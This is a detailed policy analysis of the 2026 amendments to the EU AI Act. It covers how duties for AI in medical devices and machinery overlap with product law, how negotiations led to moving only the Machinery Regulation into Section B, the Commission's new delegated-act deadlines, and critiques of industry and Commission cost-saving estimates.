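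A software update that counts as a "substantial modification" under the AI Act requires a new assessment, and medical device law has its own test for changes to an approved product. The MDCG could not say how closely the two tests would match, because the Commission had not yet written its guidelines. A company that updates its software every few months may therefore have to apply both tests to each change. However, if a system continues to learn, changes that the manufacturer has planned and the notified body has already assessed do not require a new assessment.

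The AI Act already removes one duplicate duty by limiting the incidents device manufacturers must report under it to breaches of fundamental rights. Lawmakers could have narrowed other duties in the same way without moving device law to Section B.

The shortage of notified bodies is a serious practical problem, and Osborne Clarke also calls it a bottleneck. But TEAM-NB's figure counts organisations, not certificates, so it does not show what share of manufacturers would have to look elsewhere. Moving device law to Section B would remove the need for a separate designation under the AI Act, but notified bodies would still have to find assessors who understand AI as soon as the Commission wrote AI requirements into device law.

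The lack of standards matters less for medical devices than for some other products. A device is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if a notified body already has to assess it, so its maker could not self-certify even if AI standards existed. The Machinery Regulation also always requires a notified body to assess self-evolving safety components that use machine learning. DIGITALEUROPE's complaint is stronger for toys and radio equipment, whose makers can often certify their own products.

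Section B would not necessarily produce those standards any sooner. DIGITALEUROPE itself says the Commission would first adopt delegated acts and then ask the standards bodies to write standards for each sector, which might suit the products better than general ones. The main reason manufacturers would need no AI standards in the meantime is that no detailed AI requirements would apply to them yet.

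### Fundamental rights

The Medical Device Regulation and the Machinery Regulation mainly cover health and safety. The AI Act also requires providers to manage risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. Medical device law protects some of these rights in specific situations, for instance by requiring informed consent in clinical investigations. But as the MDCG notes, the AI Act also requires verification that the system does not infringe fundamental rights.

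Suppose an AI camera stops a metal press whenever a worker's hand comes too close. If the camera stops the press unnecessarily more often for workers with dark skin, nobody gets hurt, and the press may comply with machinery law. But those workers produce less than their colleagues and could lose pay. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the manufacturer to look for biases that are likely to lead to illegal discrimination, even if they cause no injury.

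If the same camera failed to detect dark skin and the press did not stop, machinery law would clearly apply. Product law therefore covers bias that makes a product dangerous, although recital 37 might suggest that only the AI Act covers bias. Product law generally does not cover bias that makes a product unfair without making it unsafe.

Laws on equal treatment and data protection would still apply without the AI Act. But they mostly bind the employer or hospital that uses an AI system, and often help people only after they have been harmed. The AI Act requires the company that designs the system to look for possible harms before selling it.

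The AI Act's own protection of fundamental rights is also limited. It requires only some deployers of Annex III systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, so a factory need not do one for AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a product. Many products, such as pressure valves, may pose few risks to fundamental rights.

### Separating duplicates from missing requirements

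The German machinery association VDMA wanted machinery law moved to Section B, but it also proposed a narrower alternative, in which the AI Act would give way to a more specific product law "to the extent that that specific legislation covers such risks". Lawmakers could then keep some of the direct duties for a product and remove others.

For medical devices, the AI Act could defer to existing device law on managing physical risks, most accuracy testing, basic cybersecurity and the common parts of quality management. Both laws cover these areas, so patients would lose little protection. Separate files, audits and monitoring plans are procedural requirements that the AI Act already lets companies combine. Companies will benefit fully, though, only once there are enough notified bodies, usable standards and consistent definitions.

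Other duties would disappear unless the Commission wrote them into the product laws. For medical devices, these include automatic logging and much of the detail in the rules on training data and human oversight. Machinery makers would no longer have to meet standards for training data, and many would not need a quality management system or a continuous process for managing AI risks. Makers of both kinds of product would also no longer have a general duty to look for risks to fundamental rights.

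VDMA's wording is loose, because a product law can cover a risk without protecting people as well as the AI Act does. Under that wording, a manufacturer could argue that Article 10 no longer applies to a forklift's training images because machinery law already covers the risk that the forklift hits someone. The final law is stricter for products that remain in Section A, and lets the Commission limit an AI Act duty only where the product law offers equivalent or better protection.

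## How negotiations limited the plan to machinery

Parliament and the Council began negotiating on 26 March, shortly after the plenary vote. Parliament wanted to move all twelve product laws to Section B, but by 7 May it had settled for one, the Machinery Regulation. Products under the other eleven laws remain subject to the AI Act's direct duties, though the Commission can limit some of those duties.

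### The presidency's offer

Parliament and the Council negotiated in trilogues, in which the Commission also takes part. Cyprus, which held the Council's rotating presidency, spoke for the member states. On 17 April it told their ambassadors that there was "no support in the Council" for moving every law.

In that Council of the European Union note, the presidency objected that the move would make supervision inconsistent, fragment the law and leave companies less certain of their duties. It also argued that its own approach would avoid further delays to the rules and standards.

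Parliament had also cited legal uncertainty, as a reason for the transfer. The transfer could reduce uncertainty for some companies and increase it for others. A lift manufacturer might find it simpler to consult only the lift law, but a company that sells the same camera software to makers of lifts, toys and machines would have to follow three laws, which the Commission might amend at different times.

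Instead of the transfer, the presidency offered Parliament a package of five changes:

- a power for the Commission to limit AI Act duties where a product law has similar requirements for AI
- guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the procedures of the AI Act and the product laws
- a narrower definition of "safety component"
- a rule that providers need not identify risks that the system's intended purpose "manifestly" does not pose
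- confirmation that manufacturers keep their choice of conformity assessment procedure

The rule on risks responded to a worry that Article 9 would force manufacturers to assess every right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, even for a machine's emergency stop. The presidency thought the Act already limited the duty to known and reasonably foreseeable risks, but not clearly enough. The negotiators dropped only this rule from the package, and Article 9 is unchanged.

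The presidency also asked the ambassadors how much further they would go if Parliament refused. It gave them four options:

- **Option A:** the package alone.
- **Option B:** the package, plus standards work on how the AI Act's requirements complement the product laws, with integrated testing procedures.
- **Option C:** the package, plus a clarification of which risks count when classifying a product, mainly for machinery and radio equipment.
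- **Option D:** everything in option C, plus the transfer of some laws to Section B, with machinery as the example.

### The failed talks of 28 April

The ambassadors were due to discuss the options on 22 April. A day later, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI. If that is accurate, the presidency had little to offer Parliament when the second trilogue opened on 28 April.

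By then the institutions agreed on the new dates for the high-risk duties. According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, they had also come closer on several other points, but not on how to assess AI in regulated products. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters in *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* that the talks ended without a deal after 12 hours. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* cites a reporter for the news service MLex, who wrote that the talks broke down at around 2 am over the move from Section A to Section B.

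Foo's sources blamed "some countries and some lawmakers" for insisting on exemptions, so the dispute was not simply between Parliament and the governments. Germany's government was the most prominent one asking for more. Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised at the Hannover Messe, an industrial fair, on 19 April to push for exempting industrial AI "where possible", according to GMA's *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*. heise's *Chancellor Merz* notes that the promise met demands from industry.

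Even Germany asked to move only some of the twelve laws. On 30 April, Markus Richter, a state secretary in its digital ministry, recommended moving the industrial laws and leaving the rest in Section A. Agence Europe's *European Commission confident of agreement between EU Council and European Parliament* lists Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary among the countries opposed to the full transfer. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said his country favoured "simplification, but not deregulation".

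Doubters within Parliament included McNamara, one of its two rapporteurs, who saw the sense in reducing overlaps but warned that regulating AI through product laws could prove "deregulatory rather than simplifying", Casovan reports in *AI Act Omnibus*. Casovan also quotes Sebastian Hallensleben, chair of the European committee on AI standards, who hoped lawmakers would leave the Act's structure alone because changing it would invalidate some of the foundations of several years' work. His committee has an interest in keeping its standards relevant, but his warning supports the presidency's point about delay.

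The failure put both sides under pressure because, without a new law, the high-risk duties for Annex III uses would begin on 2 August 2026, and nearly all the negotiators wanted to postpone them. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of Parliament, complained that European companies that had prepared for the rules now faced "regulatory chaos".

### The agreement of 7 May

The negotiators met again on 6 May and reached a deal that night. It is close to the presidency's option D, with the standards from option B added:

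| Subject | Presidency's offer in April | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Transfer only under option D | Moved to Section B |
| Duties that overlap with a product law | Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 | Commission must specify limits to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 by 2 August 2027 |
| Guidelines on combining procedures | By 1 August 2027 | By 1 August 2027 |
| Joint standards | Only under option B | Commission must request them |
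| Safety component | Narrower definition | Narrower definition, with exclusions in Article 6 |
| Risks the system does not pose | No need to identify them | No such rule |
| Choice of conformity assessment | Confirmed | Confirmed |

The Council therefore kept the Act's structure, and Parliament got the transfer for one large industry. Germany also got less than it had asked for, because the laws on lifts, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, which are also industrial products, stay in Section A.

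In recital 42, the European Parliament and Council justify the choice of machinery by citing "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector", but they do not explain how machinery differs from lifts. One possible reason is that the Machinery Regulation already had some rules for AI, so the Commission has more to build on there than in other product laws. The industry had also lobbied hard. Hannover Messe's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026) called the deal a signal to a sector that had been warning of overregulation for months.

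### New AI requirements for machinery

The transfer removes the AI Act's direct high-risk duties for machinery, as Parliament's plan would have done for every product law. But the final law puts the Commission under a much stricter duty to replace them than Parliament's March text did:

| | Parliament's text for all twelve laws | Final law for machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated acts | Optional | Compulsory |
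| Deadline | None | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act provisions concerned | Articles 8 to 15 | Articles 8 to 15, 17, 19, 72 and 73 |
| Level of protection | No higher than the AI Act | Consistent with the AI Act |

The four additional articles cover quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The Commission must ensure that its new requirements "reflect" the relevant parts of all these provisions. It has more freedom for civil aviation, which was in Section B from the start. The final law only requires it to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules, and sets no deadline.

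The machinery mandate allows the Commission to add only "health and safety requirements" to the Machinery Regulation, whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission can require manufacturers to look for biases that are unfair but not dangerous, as when a camera stops a press too often for some workers.

The mandate also does not cover the duties of companies that use high-risk machines, such as assigning competent people to oversee them. Trade unionists have criticised the transfer for leaving safeguards for workers uncertain until the new rules apply.

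The final law also has no fallback if the Commission is late. The AI Act's direct duties would not return on 2 August 2028, because machinery would still be in Section B. Manufacturers would have to comply only with the existing machinery rules. Parliament or a government could sue the Commission for failing to act, but companies could go on selling machines in the meantime. Delay is a real risk because the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on high-risk systems.

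### An industrial robot under the new procedure

Suppose a company wants to launch an industrial robot in October 2028. An AI camera system guides the robot's arm and stops it when a worker comes too close.

The company must first determine whether the system is high-risk under Article 6(1), which still applies to machinery. The system is a safety component because one of its purposes is to prevent injuries, but it is high-risk only if the product must also undergo an outside check. The Machinery Regulation always requires one for self-evolving safety components that use machine learning. If the camera's model stays fixed after training, the company could argue that it is not self-evolving, so no outside check is compulsory and the system is not high-risk. The new AI requirements would then not apply to the robot. This problem predates the transfer, since Article 6(1) works the same way under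 Section A.

If the system is high-risk, the company finds its duties in the health and safety requirements in Annex III to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission's additions should require the company to examine the training images, for instance to see whether they include people who are kneeling or wearing dark clothes.

The company then carries out a risk assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base the assessment on current technical standards until harmonised standards are available. To avoid liability, they should also consider the state of science and technology. For example, a company that relied on an old standard for light barriers might overlook errors typical of image recognition.

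To show that its AI system complies, the company can follow harmonised standards for AI in machinery, if they exist by then. If they do not, it may use the AI Act's harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications under that Act. Authorities must then presume that the system meets the AI requirements of the Machinery Regulation. The standards committee's work therefore remains useful for machinery, but it helps the company only if it is finished in time. Without any standards, the company must work out for itself how to meet the new requirements.

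A notified body for machinery checks the robot before sale. That body does not need to be designated under the AI Act, so the Act's new list of codes for designating notified bodies leaves machinery out. The company avoids having to prove compliance with two laws, which the 2024 Act would have required. After the sale, the company must monitor the robot and report serious incidents as the delegated acts require.

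The final law does not clearly settle whether older machinery models must meet the new requirements. Under the AI Act's grace period, a lift manufacturer can keep selling an unchanged system that was on the market before August 2028, but the new requirements for the robot will come from the Machinery Regulation. EU product law normally applies to each unit when it goes on the market, so a robot built in 2029 might have to meet those requirements even if the company launched the model in 2027. Unless the Commission adds a transition rule, machinery makers could be worse off than lift makers on this point.

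### Where AI Act duties can give way to a product law

For the eleven laws still in Section A, the main concession to Parliament is Article 2(13). It allows limits on specific AI Act duties if the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the duty in question, and if the limit does not reduce the overall level of protection.

The Commission decides where these conditions are met. By 2 August 2027 it must adopt delegated acts that specify the AI systems concerned, the duties that may be limited, and the conditions and extent of each limit. A manufacturer therefore can't exempt itself from the AI Act by declaring that its product law is sufficient.

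For the stroke-detection software, the Commission could limit the AI Act's duties on physical risks and accuracy, where medical device law is already strong. It would have to keep the duties on automatic logging and on risks to fundamental rights.

Article 2(13) became stronger during the talks. In the April offer, the Commission could choose whether to act, and it could limit only the requirements for the AI system itself. The final version requires the Commission to act and extends the possible limits to Articles 17 to 25, which include the rules on quality management, corrective action and the duties of importers and distributors. The presidency had also proposed implementing acts, which the Commission adopts under the control of a committee of member states. The final law instead provides for delegated acts, which Parliament can also block.

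Koever (2026) reports in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that BEUC, the European consumer organisation, called the power a back door for future deregulation. BEUC was concerned that the Commission could later take more AI systems out of the Act without a new legislative procedure.

The final text makes a complete exemption of this kind difficult. Article 2(13) does not cover deployers' duties, conformity assessment, monitoring after sale or incident reports, so these apply whatever the Commission decides. But BEUC's concern has some basis. The Commission decides whether two different rules protect people equally well, which is often a matter of judgement. Its power also lasts for five years and normally renews automatically, which suggests that it can add further limits after the 2027 deadline.

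Article 2(13) may help companies less than they hope. TÜV AI.Lab found AI-specific requirements in only one product law, presumably the Machinery Regulation, which is no longer in Section A. For toys or lifts, the Commission may find few provisions that match the AI Act's rules on training data, logging or human oversight.

### Guidelines, joint standards and the choice of assessment

The guidelines due by 1 August 2027 must explain how companies can use the options for combining compliance work that the AI Act has had since 2024. The presidency argued that companies were not using these options because they were unsure how to apply them. If that is right, the guidelines could save manufacturers a good deal of work without removing any duty. They are due a year before the duties for products begin, which is late for a company that takes three years to develop a medical device.

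The final law also amends Article 40(2) to require the Commission to request joint standards "without undue delay". These should help a manufacturer comply with both the AI Act and the law covering its product. A lift company could then follow one standard for testing an AI brake control instead of comparing two.

This help may take a long time to arrive. Under recital 21, the joint standards should build on harmonised standards already published for the AI Act and the product laws, and those for the AI Act are late. The law sets no delivery date. It also calls for "standardisation deliverables", which need not be harmonised standards. Technical reports, for example, can offer useful advice, but following them gives a company no legal presumption of compliance.

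Article 43(3) now confirms that a manufacturer does not have to use a notified body merely because its product includes high-risk AI, which corrects a possible misunderstanding of the Act. But the old condition remains, so a toy maker that normally certifies its own products still has to use a notified body until there are AI standards or specifications to follow.

Two other changes to Article 43(3) affect manufacturers. A product that is high-risk under both Section A and Annex III now follows the assessment procedure in its product law. This settles which procedure applies to software that is both a medical device and a tool for triaging emergency patients. The assessment must also cover the provider's quality management system under the AI Act, which gives assessors more to check, although lawmakers call this a technical correction.

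### The final votes

Parliament's two committees approved the deal by a large majority in early June, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Duma (*Европейският парламент одобри гаранции за защита на гражданите*, 2026). Kristian Vigenin, who led on the file for the Socialists and Democrats in the civil liberties committee, welcomed the compromise.

The full Parliament approved it on 16 June. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, gives the result, which was much less clear than in March:

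| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating position, 26 March | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| Final agreement, 16 June | 423 | 57 | 174 |

Support fell from 89% to 65% of the members voting or abstaining, mostly because 174 members abstained. The totals do not show why they did so. Only Kokalari's group, the European People's Party, has that many members, and it is unlikely to have abstained as a bloc on a deal she negotiated. The abstentions therefore probably came from several groups. Some members may have wanted to move more product laws, while others may have objected to moving machinery or to other parts of the package. Abstaining let them withhold support without endangering the postponement of duties that were originally due to start less than seven weeks later.

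The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed the law on 8 July.

### The Commission's deadlines

In August 2026, Ståhl and Romani wrote of a two-year limbo for machinery while the Commission prepared the new requirements. In December 2026, the deadlines for both sets of delegated acts are still ahead:

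| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Publish guidelines on combining procedures |
| 2 August 2027 | Adopt delegated acts under Article 2(13) |
| 2 August 2028 | Have AI requirements for machinery in application |

The Commission has about eight months left for the acts under Article 2(13) and twenty for those on machinery. In practice it has less than twenty months for machinery, because Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend that period by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission must notify them of the acts by early April 2028. Manufacturers would then have at most four months between seeing the adopted text and having to comply with it, so they need a reliable draft much earlier.

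The deadline for the acts under Article 2(13) applies only to their adoption. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, or six with an extension. If the Commission adopts the acts on the last permitted day, they may not enter into force until February 2028, half a year before the duties for products begin. By then, a device maker that wants to avoid duplicate work may already have done much of it.

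### The proposal on medical devices

Medical devices could still be moved to Section B. The Commission proposed this in December 2025 as part of a separate revision of the rules for these devices, and the May agreement did not settle that proposal. Casovan reports that the Commission did not support Parliament's general carve-out in April, so it has apparently been willing to move medical devices but not every regulated product.

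If Parliament and the Council adopted that part of the revision before August 2028, the AI Act's direct high-risk duties would never take effect for these devices. Article 2(13) would also become irrelevant to them, because it limits duties only where a law in Section A offers equivalent protection. The level of protection would depend on what replaced the direct duties. Lawmakers could copy the machinery model, with compulsory AI requirements and a fixed date, or give the Commission the looser duty it has for aviation.

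Uncertainty about the transfer already complicates planning. Notified bodies for medical devices that want to assess high-risk AI must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, but they would no longer need that designation for devices if the transfer went through. Some may wait for the outcome, which would prolong the shortage that manufacturers complain about. Device makers must also choose between preparing for the direct duties now and hoping that lawmakers remove them.

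Parliament already voted once to move medical devices, in March 2026, but the Council would probably be harder to persuade. Seven governments opposed the full transfer that spring, and even Germany wanted to move only the industrial laws.

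## Which companies gain, and how much

Machinery makers of every size gain most from the final law, but nobody has measured how much they save. The Commission's estimate covers only its own proposal, which did not move the product laws, and Parliament's amendments contain no estimate of the savings from moving them. DIGITALEUROPE claims that a typical SME would save up to €600,000, but the study it cites does not support that figure. For small mid-caps (SMCs), the Commission expects savings of about €2,000 a year per company.

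### The Commission's estimate

In its proposal, the European Commission projected savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million and expected SMEs and SMCs to benefit in particular. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, gives the calculation. The total is an annual figure with five parts:

| Proposed measure | Calculation | Saving per year | In the final law |
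|---|---|---|---|
| No AI literacy duty for companies | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million | Milder duty instead |
| High-risk duties wait for standards | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million | Delay with fixed dates |
| AI Office takes over some national supervision | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million | Largely kept |
| Simplified documentation for SMCs | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million | Kept |
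| No registration of exempt systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 | Shorter entry instead |

SMC relief therefore accounts for less than 1% of the total, while AI literacy accounts for between half and three quarters. The Commission assumed that the literacy duty cost €1,000 a year for each EU company that uses AI and has at least ten employees, beyond the training it would provide anyway. The Commission had little evidence for that amount. In a survey of companies in the AI Pact, a voluntary programme for preparing for the Act, 36% expected to spend up to €10,000 a year. Almost half the respondents had more than 750 employees, so the Commission chose a much lower average.

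Much of this saving disappeared when Parliament insisted on keeping a literacy duty. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), companies must in practice still document their training and awareness programmes, so they still pay for the courses. Without the savings on literacy and registration, the Commission's total falls to between €74 million and €210 million a year, nearly all of it from the delay. The same calculation applies to Parliament's position, which also kept both duties.

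The estimate of savings from the delay starts from the Commission's original impact assessment of the AI Act, which put the high-risk duties at a maximum of €100 million to €500 million a year for all providers together, plus about €100 million for verification. The Commission then asked AI Pact companies how much more they would pay if they had to comply without harmonised standards, and calculated an average increase of 34%. But 40% of respondents gave no figure, and the average is 34% only if they are counted as expecting no increase. Among those who answered, the average increase is about 57%, which would raise the saving to between €113 million and €340 million.

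The estimate may also be too high. Companies that want a delay have an incentive to predict large costs. The saving also depends on the standards being ready when the duties begin, and the final law's fixed dates do not guarantee that.

Some accounts credit small companies with savings that come from other measures. Eunews (2025) reported that simplifications for SMEs and SMCs, including simpler documentation, would save at least €225 million a year. That is the Commission's figure for AI literacy and SMC documentation combined, and documentation accounts for only €2.5 million. The German AI Association's position paper on the proposal cites projected savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives that figure for the whole digital package, which also changes the rules on data and cybersecurity.

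### How many small companies benefit

The European Commission estimated that 1,250 of the EU's roughly 38,000 small mid-caps provide high-risk AI. It assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that the high-risk duties affect 10% of the developers, but these numbers multiply to only about 520. Leaving out the 41% gives roughly 1,270, so the Commission may have skipped that step. With 520 companies, the annual saving would be about €1 million instead of €2.5 million.

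The figure of 520 is rough. The Commission put the share of developers affected at between 5% and 15%, which gives 260 to 780 companies. The 41% is the rate for all companies with at least 250 employees, including some far larger than an SMC. The Commission also cites no source for the assumption that a third of users are developers. AI use is growing, so the number could be higher by the time the duties begin.

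The €2,000 saving per system is a quarter of the Commission's earlier €8,000 estimate for documenting a high-risk system and providing information about it. An SMC with five such systems might save €10,000 a year, or 0.01% of a turnover of €100 million. The estimate excludes the lower caps on fines, which save money only for companies that break the law.

Some SMEs could gain more than that from the simplified option for quality management. The Commission expected its proposal to open this option to about 7,000 more companies but did not estimate how much they would save. The final law will help fewer companies because it excludes SMEs with partner or linked enterprises.

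CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had studied the AI Act's costs for the Commission, estimated in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that a completely new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. If the simplified option cut the lower set-up cost by a tenth, an SME would save about €19,000. A company that already has a quality management system would save less.

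Most small companies gain nothing from either measure. As the Irish government's *AI Act – SME Test* notes, the Commission concluded in 2021 that the Act would not affect most SMEs, because its obligations concern high-risk uses.

### Where the €600,000 comes from

In its response to the May agreement, DIGITALEUROPE described the €600,000 as "duplicative Year 1 compliance costs". It cited *European AI Standards* by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), who had interviewed 23 organisations about the costs and difficulties they expected from the Act's technical standards. The organisations had between 5 and 4,000 employees and included the AI developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The study puts compliance costs at €100,000 to €300,000 a year and does not contain the €600,000 figure.

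Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, DIGITALEUROPE's director general, had shown how to reach the higher figure two months earlier. In a footnote, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, lists €300,000 for operations, €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. In the study, these amounts come from different companies:

- AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, which the authors call a significant burden for a start-up with fewer than 20 employees.
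- One medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000.
- Legal technology companies reported annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000.

The study does not attribute any of these amounts to a machinery maker. Adding them up probably also counts some costs twice, since the legal technology companies' annual costs likely include staff.

The word "duplicative" is a bigger problem, because the companies described what they expected to spend on the AI Act without separating out the work that another law already required. In the joint industry letter of March, MedTech Europe, DIGITALEUROPE and the other signatories gave the same €600,000 as a company's total initial costs, but by May DIGITALEUROPE was presenting all of it as duplication.

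Machinery makers will still have to do much of this work under the Commission's new machinery rules. A manufacturer saves the cost of proving compliance with a second law, and perhaps of finding a notified body designated under both. It would save the full cost of the AI Act's requirements only if the Commission's rules were late or weak, which would also leave the people who work with its machines less protected.

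The people and groups behind these figures have mixed interests. Kilian is a board member of the German AI Association, whose members want lower costs, but he also heads CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems and can expect more business from strict rules. Ebel works for CertifAI, and Jäck works for the policy institute of the venture capital firm General Catalyst. DIGITALEUROPE uses an SME as its example, but its members include 120 large corporations, which also benefit from the machinery transfer.

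DIGITALEUROPE was more careful in 2023. After a trial with companies, its *Sandboxing the AI Act* concluded that nobody could yet determine the full cost of compliance accurately. That was still true in 2026, because the high-risk duties had not begun to apply.

### Older estimates

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, warned that a business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs for a high-risk product, or about 40% of its profits. CEPS, whose study was the source of the figure, replied that the Center had probably added the highest set-up cost of a quality management system to a year's maintenance. A company pays the set-up cost once, however many products it sells, and only if it has no such system already.

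Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's paper, defended counting these systems. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff considered it misleading to count them because most companies that make AI already have one. That may be true of medical technology, but for many machinery makers the cost would be new and not a duplicate.

CEPS also rejected the Center's estimate that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. The Center had apparently applied a 17% cost to all AI spending. CEPS had calculated that percentage only for high-risk systems, which it assumed to be a tenth of the total, and only for companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. CEPS was defending its own work, but its objection is sound.

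Both claims resurfaced in the 2026 campaign. Bonefeld-Dahl warned that small firms could lose "up to 40% of profits". The article's title also includes a figure of €31 billion, which the text does not explain but which is close to the Center's old total. DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate of the Act's cost is €3.3 billion a year, at least five times the Commission's estimate.

The estimates for single companies measure different things:

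| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CEPS | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | A new quality management system |
| Center for Data Innovation | Up to €400,000 | One high-risk product, including a quality management system |
| Kilian and colleagues | €100,000–300,000 a year | Costs that companies expect from AI Act standards |
| DIGITALEUROPE | Up to €600,000 in the first year | Costs that it describes as duplicate |

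No estimate in the table isolates the cost of meeting two sets of rules for the same product, though that cost probably exists. The interview-based white paper *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) found that companies struggled more with overlaps between the AI Act and laws such as the Machinery Regulation than with the Act itself. This finding supports DIGITALEUROPE's complaint but does not verify its figure.

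### Large and small manufacturers

Small mid-cap support stops at 750 employees, while the machinery transfer has no size limit. If the transfer saved a manufacturer €40,000 (an illustrative figure) for each product with high-risk AI, a company with 60 employees, one such product and a turnover of €10 million would save €40,000, or 0.4% of its turnover. A group with 20,000 employees, 30 such products and a turnover of €5 billion would save €1.2 million, or 0.02%. The group would save 30 times as much, but the saving would matter more to the small company.

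Large companies are also more likely to use AI, and so to have compliance costs to save on. In the Eurostat data that the European Commission used, 41% of large companies use AI, compared with 13.5% of all companies with at least ten employees. Bonefeld-Dahl points out that Europe has 2.2 million manufacturing companies, but the transfer helps only those that put high-risk AI into machinery.

One of Bonefeld-Dahl's examples shows what a manufacturer might gain. Animals kept setting off a factory's light barriers at night and stopping production, so the company developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects. It dropped the project after looking at the AI Act's requirements, which in this account included technical documentation, evidence on bias and monitoring after sale. The transfer might have saved the project if the obstacle was the cost of satisfying two laws. But the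 new machinery rules must also cover documentation and monitoring, and the GDPR would still require the data protection assessment that the company also listed.

### Who gained and who was left out

Parliament's plan would have spread the benefits among manufacturers much more widely:

| Companies | Parliament's position | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| SMEs | Simplified quality management for all | Only without partner or linked enterprises |
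| SMCs | Simplified form and lower fines for most breaches | Almost the same |
| Machinery makers | No direct high-risk duties | No direct high-risk duties, but equivalent rules due by August 2028 |
| Makers of medical devices, toys, lifts and other products in Section A | No direct high-risk duties | Direct duties, which the Commission can limit |
| Suppliers of AI models | Detailed duty to help customers | Written agreements with customers |

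Medical technology companies lost the most in the negotiations. DIGITALEUROPE says 95% of them are SMEs, so Parliament's plan would have helped many small companies that the final law leaves out. They may still benefit from limits on individual duties or from the separate proposal on medical devices. Makers of radio equipment get partial relief, because they keep the direct duties but fewer of their products will count as high-risk.

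Medical technology companies get the largest exemption. They are also better prepared than most, having worked with safety law for decades. Kilian and colleagues found that experience with the Medical Device Regulation made compliance easier, and one healthcare company told them that its existing data practices would help. Companies in fields without similar rules, such as education, had more difficulty working out what to do. These companies fall under Annex III, for which neither Parliament nor the Council proposed a carve-out, so a start-up that sells exam-grading software, for example, gets mainly extra time.

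Suppliers of AI models gain little and take on new work, which benefits the companies that build high-risk systems on their models.

The final law gives companies from outside the EU most of the same relief as European ones. An American or Japanese robot maker benefits from the machinery transfer on every robot it sells in the EU, just as a German one does. The change may still help European manufacturers more if they make a larger share of their sales there. Companies from outside Europe may also influence the standards that everyone has to follow. According to the OECD's *Making digital regulation work*, large multinationals, many of them non-European, dominate the committees that write these standards.

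The delay postpones income from AI assessments for notified bodies and testing companies. Notified bodies for machinery keep their customers and no longer need a designation under the AI Act, but specialised AI testers may find it harder to enter that market. Law firms and consultancies probably gain, at least for now. A company that makes both machines and lifts has to follow two incomplete sets of AI rules.

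### How industry judged the result

DIGITALEUROPE was delighted with the outcome for machinery. Bonefeld-Dahl, speaking for the group, called the agreement "Draghi 1, Red Tape 0" but accused lawmakers of having "dropped the ball" on medical technology and connected devices.

Start-up groups mainly wanted time and support. In autumn 2025, *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* argued that small companies could not comply while essential tools were missing. Its author, Sebastiano Toffaletti, heads the European DIGITAL SME Alliance. The German AI Association welcomed the Commission's proposal as relief for start-ups, SMEs and SMCs. The final law gave both groups the delay they wanted, but much of the support they asked for is still to come.

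ACT (2026), which lobbies for app developers, was pleased that SMCs now get some of the treatment SMEs have, since it expects many of its members to outgrow SME status. But it regretted that the rules for general-purpose models had not become lighter and doubted that there would be enough notified bodies. It also pointed out that a later deadline does not make compliance cheaper once the duties apply. ACT presents itself as a voice for small companies, but Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of its funding came from Apple.

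Businesses had similar complaints about the EU's simplification campaign as a whole. For *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026), Politico interviewed 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which found the campaign too slow, costly and complicated. A representative of the employers' federation BusinessEurope said the effort was "drowning in the inertia" of technical talks.

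The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo goes further in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calling the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the standards are still unfinished, notified bodies are still scarce, and a company unsure which assessment it needs may stay unsure for longer. Raposo adds that uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time. The Good Lobby (2026), a non-profit, also says that uncertainty favours large technology companies.

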